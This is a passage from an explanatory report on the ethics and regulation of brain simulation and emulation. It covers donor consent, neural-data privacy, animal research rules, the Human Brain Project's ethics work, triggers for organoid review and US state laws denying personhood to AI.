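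This is a serious problem for human emulation because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings without stimulation often can't determine a model's parameters. Living tissue removed during surgery can partly fill the gap. Researchers can keep slices alive for hours or days and do experiments on the cells that they could not do on the patient, but a slice has lost most of its connections to the rest of the brain.

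### Surgical tissue and donated brains

H01, the mapped piece of human cortex, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had to remove it to reach diseased tissue deeper in her temporal lobe. In the United States, researchers generally need consent, or a waiver from an ethics board, to use tissue they can trace to a patient. If they can't tell whose tissue it is, federal rules usually don't count the work as research on a human subject, so they may not need specific consent.

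That seems reasonable for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, which could not reproduce anybody's mind, but a whole brain is different. Mapping destroys the brain, so a complete human connectome will have to come from someone who has died. American adults can agree in advance to donate their brains to research, and if they die without deciding, their relatives can usually donate for them. A family could therefore agree to the mapping of a relative's brain even if that person had never considered it.

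Scientists who grow brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue made from human stem cells, face a milder version of this problem. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) summarises the 2025 Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others in California. Cell donors usually give broad consent, which lets researchers choose how to use the cells. Participants thought that some donors who accept stem cell research might object to researchers growing brain tissue from their cells, especially if the tissue is transplanted into an animal or used as part of a computer. But asking about every possible use would burden donors and researchers, and the participants did not agree on what to ask.

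They also discussed donors who fear that an organoid might keep their memories. This is scientifically implausible because an organoid grows from cells that never stored memories. An accurate emulation, however, would have the donor's memories by design, including private facts about friends and relatives who had not consented.

Consent to research normally includes the right to withdraw, which a donor can't use after death. An emulation of the donor might ask the researchers to stop, but rules written for living volunteers don't settle whether its request would count. Researchers could at least use the consent form to ask donors separately for permission to map the brain, publish the map, run a model of the brain and copy the model.

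### Privacy of brain data

Several US states now protect neural data, meaning measurements of the activity of a person's nervous system. Colorado and California added it to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. California's law applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, such as a large maker of headsets that read brain waves, but not to most university research.

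These laws do little to protect a brain donor, because a connectome records the brain's structure rather than its activity, and the donor is dead. The European Union's general privacy law does not cover dead people either, although member states can add their own protections.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Such an order would be harder to carry out for a digital twin of a living person, because removing a recording's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the recording. If Stanford trains one model on scans of about 100 people and one of them withdraws, the team might have to retrain it without that person's scans to remove the scans' influence completely.

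Wang and Liu (2025) report in *Ethical Innovation in Neurotechnology* that China's science ministry has issued an ethical guideline for medical research that uses neurotechnology on people.

### Animal research and the case for replacing it

In the United States, a committee at each institution reviews animal experiments, considering how much pain and distress each will cause and when researchers should end the experiment. The rules for research funded by federal health agencies cover all live vertebrates. EU law also covers octopuses and their relatives. Neither set of rules covers worms or flies, the easiest animals to emulate, so researchers can record from, stimulate and dissect them with little oversight.

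EU law protects zebrafish larvae only once they can feed themselves, at about five days old. Larvae in emulation research are typically five to seven days old, so a one-day difference in age can decide whether the law applies.

EU law also requires scientists to use a recognised alternative to live animals where one exists, which gives simulations an ethical purpose if they work well enough. American drug regulation is moving the same way. In 2022 Congress ended the requirement to test new drugs on animals and listed computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of immune proteins. The agency aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years.

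So far the plan does little for brain simulation. The computer models it promotes predict things like where a drug goes in the body and whether it is toxic, which doesn't require simulating a brain. To replace mice in a study of epilepsy, a brain model would have to predict the effects of drugs that weren't used to build it. The mouse digital twins can't do this, and the Allen Institute has so far shown its detailed model of the mouse cortex only at rest.

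Any count of the animals a brain model spares also has to subtract those that researchers use to build it. If a simulated mouse brain took 5,000 mice to build and then spared 500 a year, it would take ten years to spare as many mice as it used.

### Whether anything limits a running simulation

In the United States, federally funded scientists need a committee's approval to hurt a live mouse in an experiment, but not to do the same to a simulated mouse, because the rules on animal research protect live vertebrates and those on human research protect living individuals. Henry Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, makes a similar point about organoids in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, saying that they are neither human subjects nor animals, so no regulator looks at "the organoids as organoids".

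Laws on AI don't fill the gap. The EU's AI Act mainly addresses risks to people and exempts systems that exist only for scientific research. China comes closer to a general rule. Its *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* require every organisation that does potentially problematic research to set up an ethics committee, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET highlights genetic engineering of human germ cells, brain implants that connect to computers, and some AI systems as topics that need review. It does not mention brain simulation, though a committee could presumably choose to examine it. China's rules matter here because both of the human-scale models with wiring from brain scans ran there.

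Funders can also set limits without any law. In 2021 the National Academies' *Oversight and Governance* described government and private funding decisions as "de facto limits" on organoid research. Such decisions could limit simulations too, especially large ones. Supercomputer operators can also set limits. The computing centre's rules prevented Golosio and colleagues from running a larger network on Leonardo, though the rules were presumably meant to share the machine fairly, not to protect the network. Operators could add an ethical condition, but it would not cover models of worms and flies, which run on ordinary computers.

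### The Human Brain Project's ethics programme

The Human Brain Project is a useful example of an ethics programme for simulation in practice. A 2015 draft of its funding agreement, *SP 12 Ethics and Society*, lists "ethics of simulation" as one of the programme's three objectives, alongside data protection and disorders of the mind and brain. The project had a committee on ethical, legal and social questions and later an Ethics Advisory Board. Its Foresight Lab at King's College London worked from 2013 to 2020 to anticipate the social and ethical effects of the project's work (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023, *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*).

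One of the programme's clearest practical results concerned misuse. The ethics group published an opinion on "dual use", the possibility that others could use civilian research for harmful ends, such as weapons. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*, the project responded by setting up a working group to evaluate its own research for this risk and to pass the recommendations on to governments, the European Commission and research associations.

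The Human Brain Project's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* warns that digital twins are still some way from making accurate predictions for individuals. Farisco had earlier worried that a general simulation would lose the features of the particular brain a doctor wants to treat. In his view, there are billions of different brains and no such thing as "the brain" to simulate. The ethics vision of EBRAINS, the project's successor, emphasises human rights, including mental privacy.

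*Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience* (2016) appeared with seven commentaries. One was about how likely impressive benefits were, which was a good question given what Markram had promised.

All this advice is valuable, but it concerns people whom brain research might harm, mislead or expose. It does not cover when a modeller should stop an experiment to protect the simulation itself. The disputes that disrupted the Human Brain Project were about management and scientific aims.

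### What triggers review of brain organoids

Organoids are the closest comparison, because scientists also build them to resemble brains and nobody knows whether a more advanced one could feel anything. Many institutions and journals use the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts experiments into categories:

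| Type of research | What the guidelines require |
|---|---|
| Brain organoids in a dish (category 1A) | No specialised ethics review |
| Human stem cells in animal embryos, briefly and in a dish (1B) | A report to the oversight body, but normally no further review |
| Human neural cells in the brain of an animal after birth | Review by an animal research committee with added expertise |
| Models of human embryos with an organised three-dimensional structure (2) | Specialised review and approval |

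The ISSCR exempts organoids because it sees no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. It adds that researchers should watch for ethical problems as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together. According to ISSCR (2025), that year's revision changed only the sections on embryo models, so the text on organoids dates from 2021. (The Asilomar report describes organoid work in a dish as subject to reporting, but the guidelines put it in the exempt category.)

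Brain organoids have advanced quickly in the meantime. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference, the largest now contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and some have survived for almost two years. Participants still thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient. Organoids in a dish have no senses, no way to act and no body to regulate. They also lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals.

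Some simulations already have rough versions of features that organoids lack. BAAIWorm has a body that responds to chemicals, and Fudan's model includes both a thalamus and a cortex. Regulators therefore can't simply assume that the reasons for exempting organoids also apply to software, though these features don't show that either simulation can feel.

Participants at Asilomar suggested that some combination of size, complexity and function should trigger mandatory review, but set no thresholds. They also listed signs to monitor, such as sustained rhythmic activity and responses to stimuli. The table applies several possible triggers to existing models, using an arbitrary size threshold of one million neurons.

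| Possible trigger | Effect on existing simulations |
|---|---|
| More than a million neurons | Includes the K computer's randomly wired network but not the model of a whole fly brain |
| Sustained rhythmic activity | Includes even the three-neuron models of the lobster's stomach rhythm |
| Behaviour that responds to stimuli | Includes BAAIWorm's 136 neurons but not the mouse cortex on Fugaku, which has no body |
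| Close resemblance to an animal that may be sentient | Might include the fly model, depending on how accurate a copy has to be |

The last trigger seems to suit software best, because modellers usually know which animal they are trying to copy, but it would also need an agreed test of the model's accuracy.

The rules for embryo models are a better template for the review itself. Scientists have to explain why a simpler model would not do, propose a time limit linked to stages of development, and report back as the work proceeds. The ISSCR never allows the work to be open-ended. A committee could ask a brain modeller similar questions, such as whether the experiment needs the circuits for pain and how many hours of activity it will simulate, without first having to decide whether the model is sentient.

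Oversight of organoids may soon become stricter. In 2025, China's science ministry issued a guideline that sets higher standards for brain organoids (Wang and Liu, *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research*, 2025). In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) called for guidance on best practice now and a new approach to regulation later. In the first of its nine recommendations, the council asks the government to explore future laws on emerging biotechnologies in general. The British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) reports that a group of British organisations agreed in July 2026 to write the guidance, which should cover sentience and how to monitor research.

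The Asilomar working groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Many participants study organoids or fund such work, which may have influenced that preference. Their report proposes two to three years of work on a first set of guidelines and a system for tracking the field. One group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is being done, because there is no central record.

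### Laws that deny personhood to software

Some American states have passed laws whose wording could cover a simulated brain, although their sponsors were mostly thinking of chatbots and robots. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) ban legal personhood for AI and that similar bills have appeared in 12 states since 2022.

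Tennessee's law, which took its final form in April 2026, is among the broadest. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025), a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any machine. An emulation of a human brain would be software on a machine, so it could not be a legal person there, however closely it resembled the donor. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) describes an earlier version that would also have excluded machines from the legal meaning of "life".

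Other bills address whether software can feel. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would do much the same, and it defines AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning. A working human emulation would clearly meet that part of the definition. Fudan's model probably would not, because it can't learn, and whether an emulated mouse would is debatable.

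Legislatures can repeal such laws, though AI Frontiers is right that repeal can be difficult. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that these laws close the question permanently. AI Frontiers also accepts one argument for restrictions that applies directly to emulations. If digital persons could vote, a company could gain thousands of votes by making thousands of copies.

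None of these laws stops anyone from running a simulation. Denying personhood also doesn't rule out protection from cruelty. Idaho's law denies personhood to animals too, but the state still punishes people who abuse them. A declaration that software can't feel, as in the Missouri and Ohio bills, would be a bigger obstacle to protecting an emulated mouse, because the main reason for laws against cruelty is that animals can suffer.
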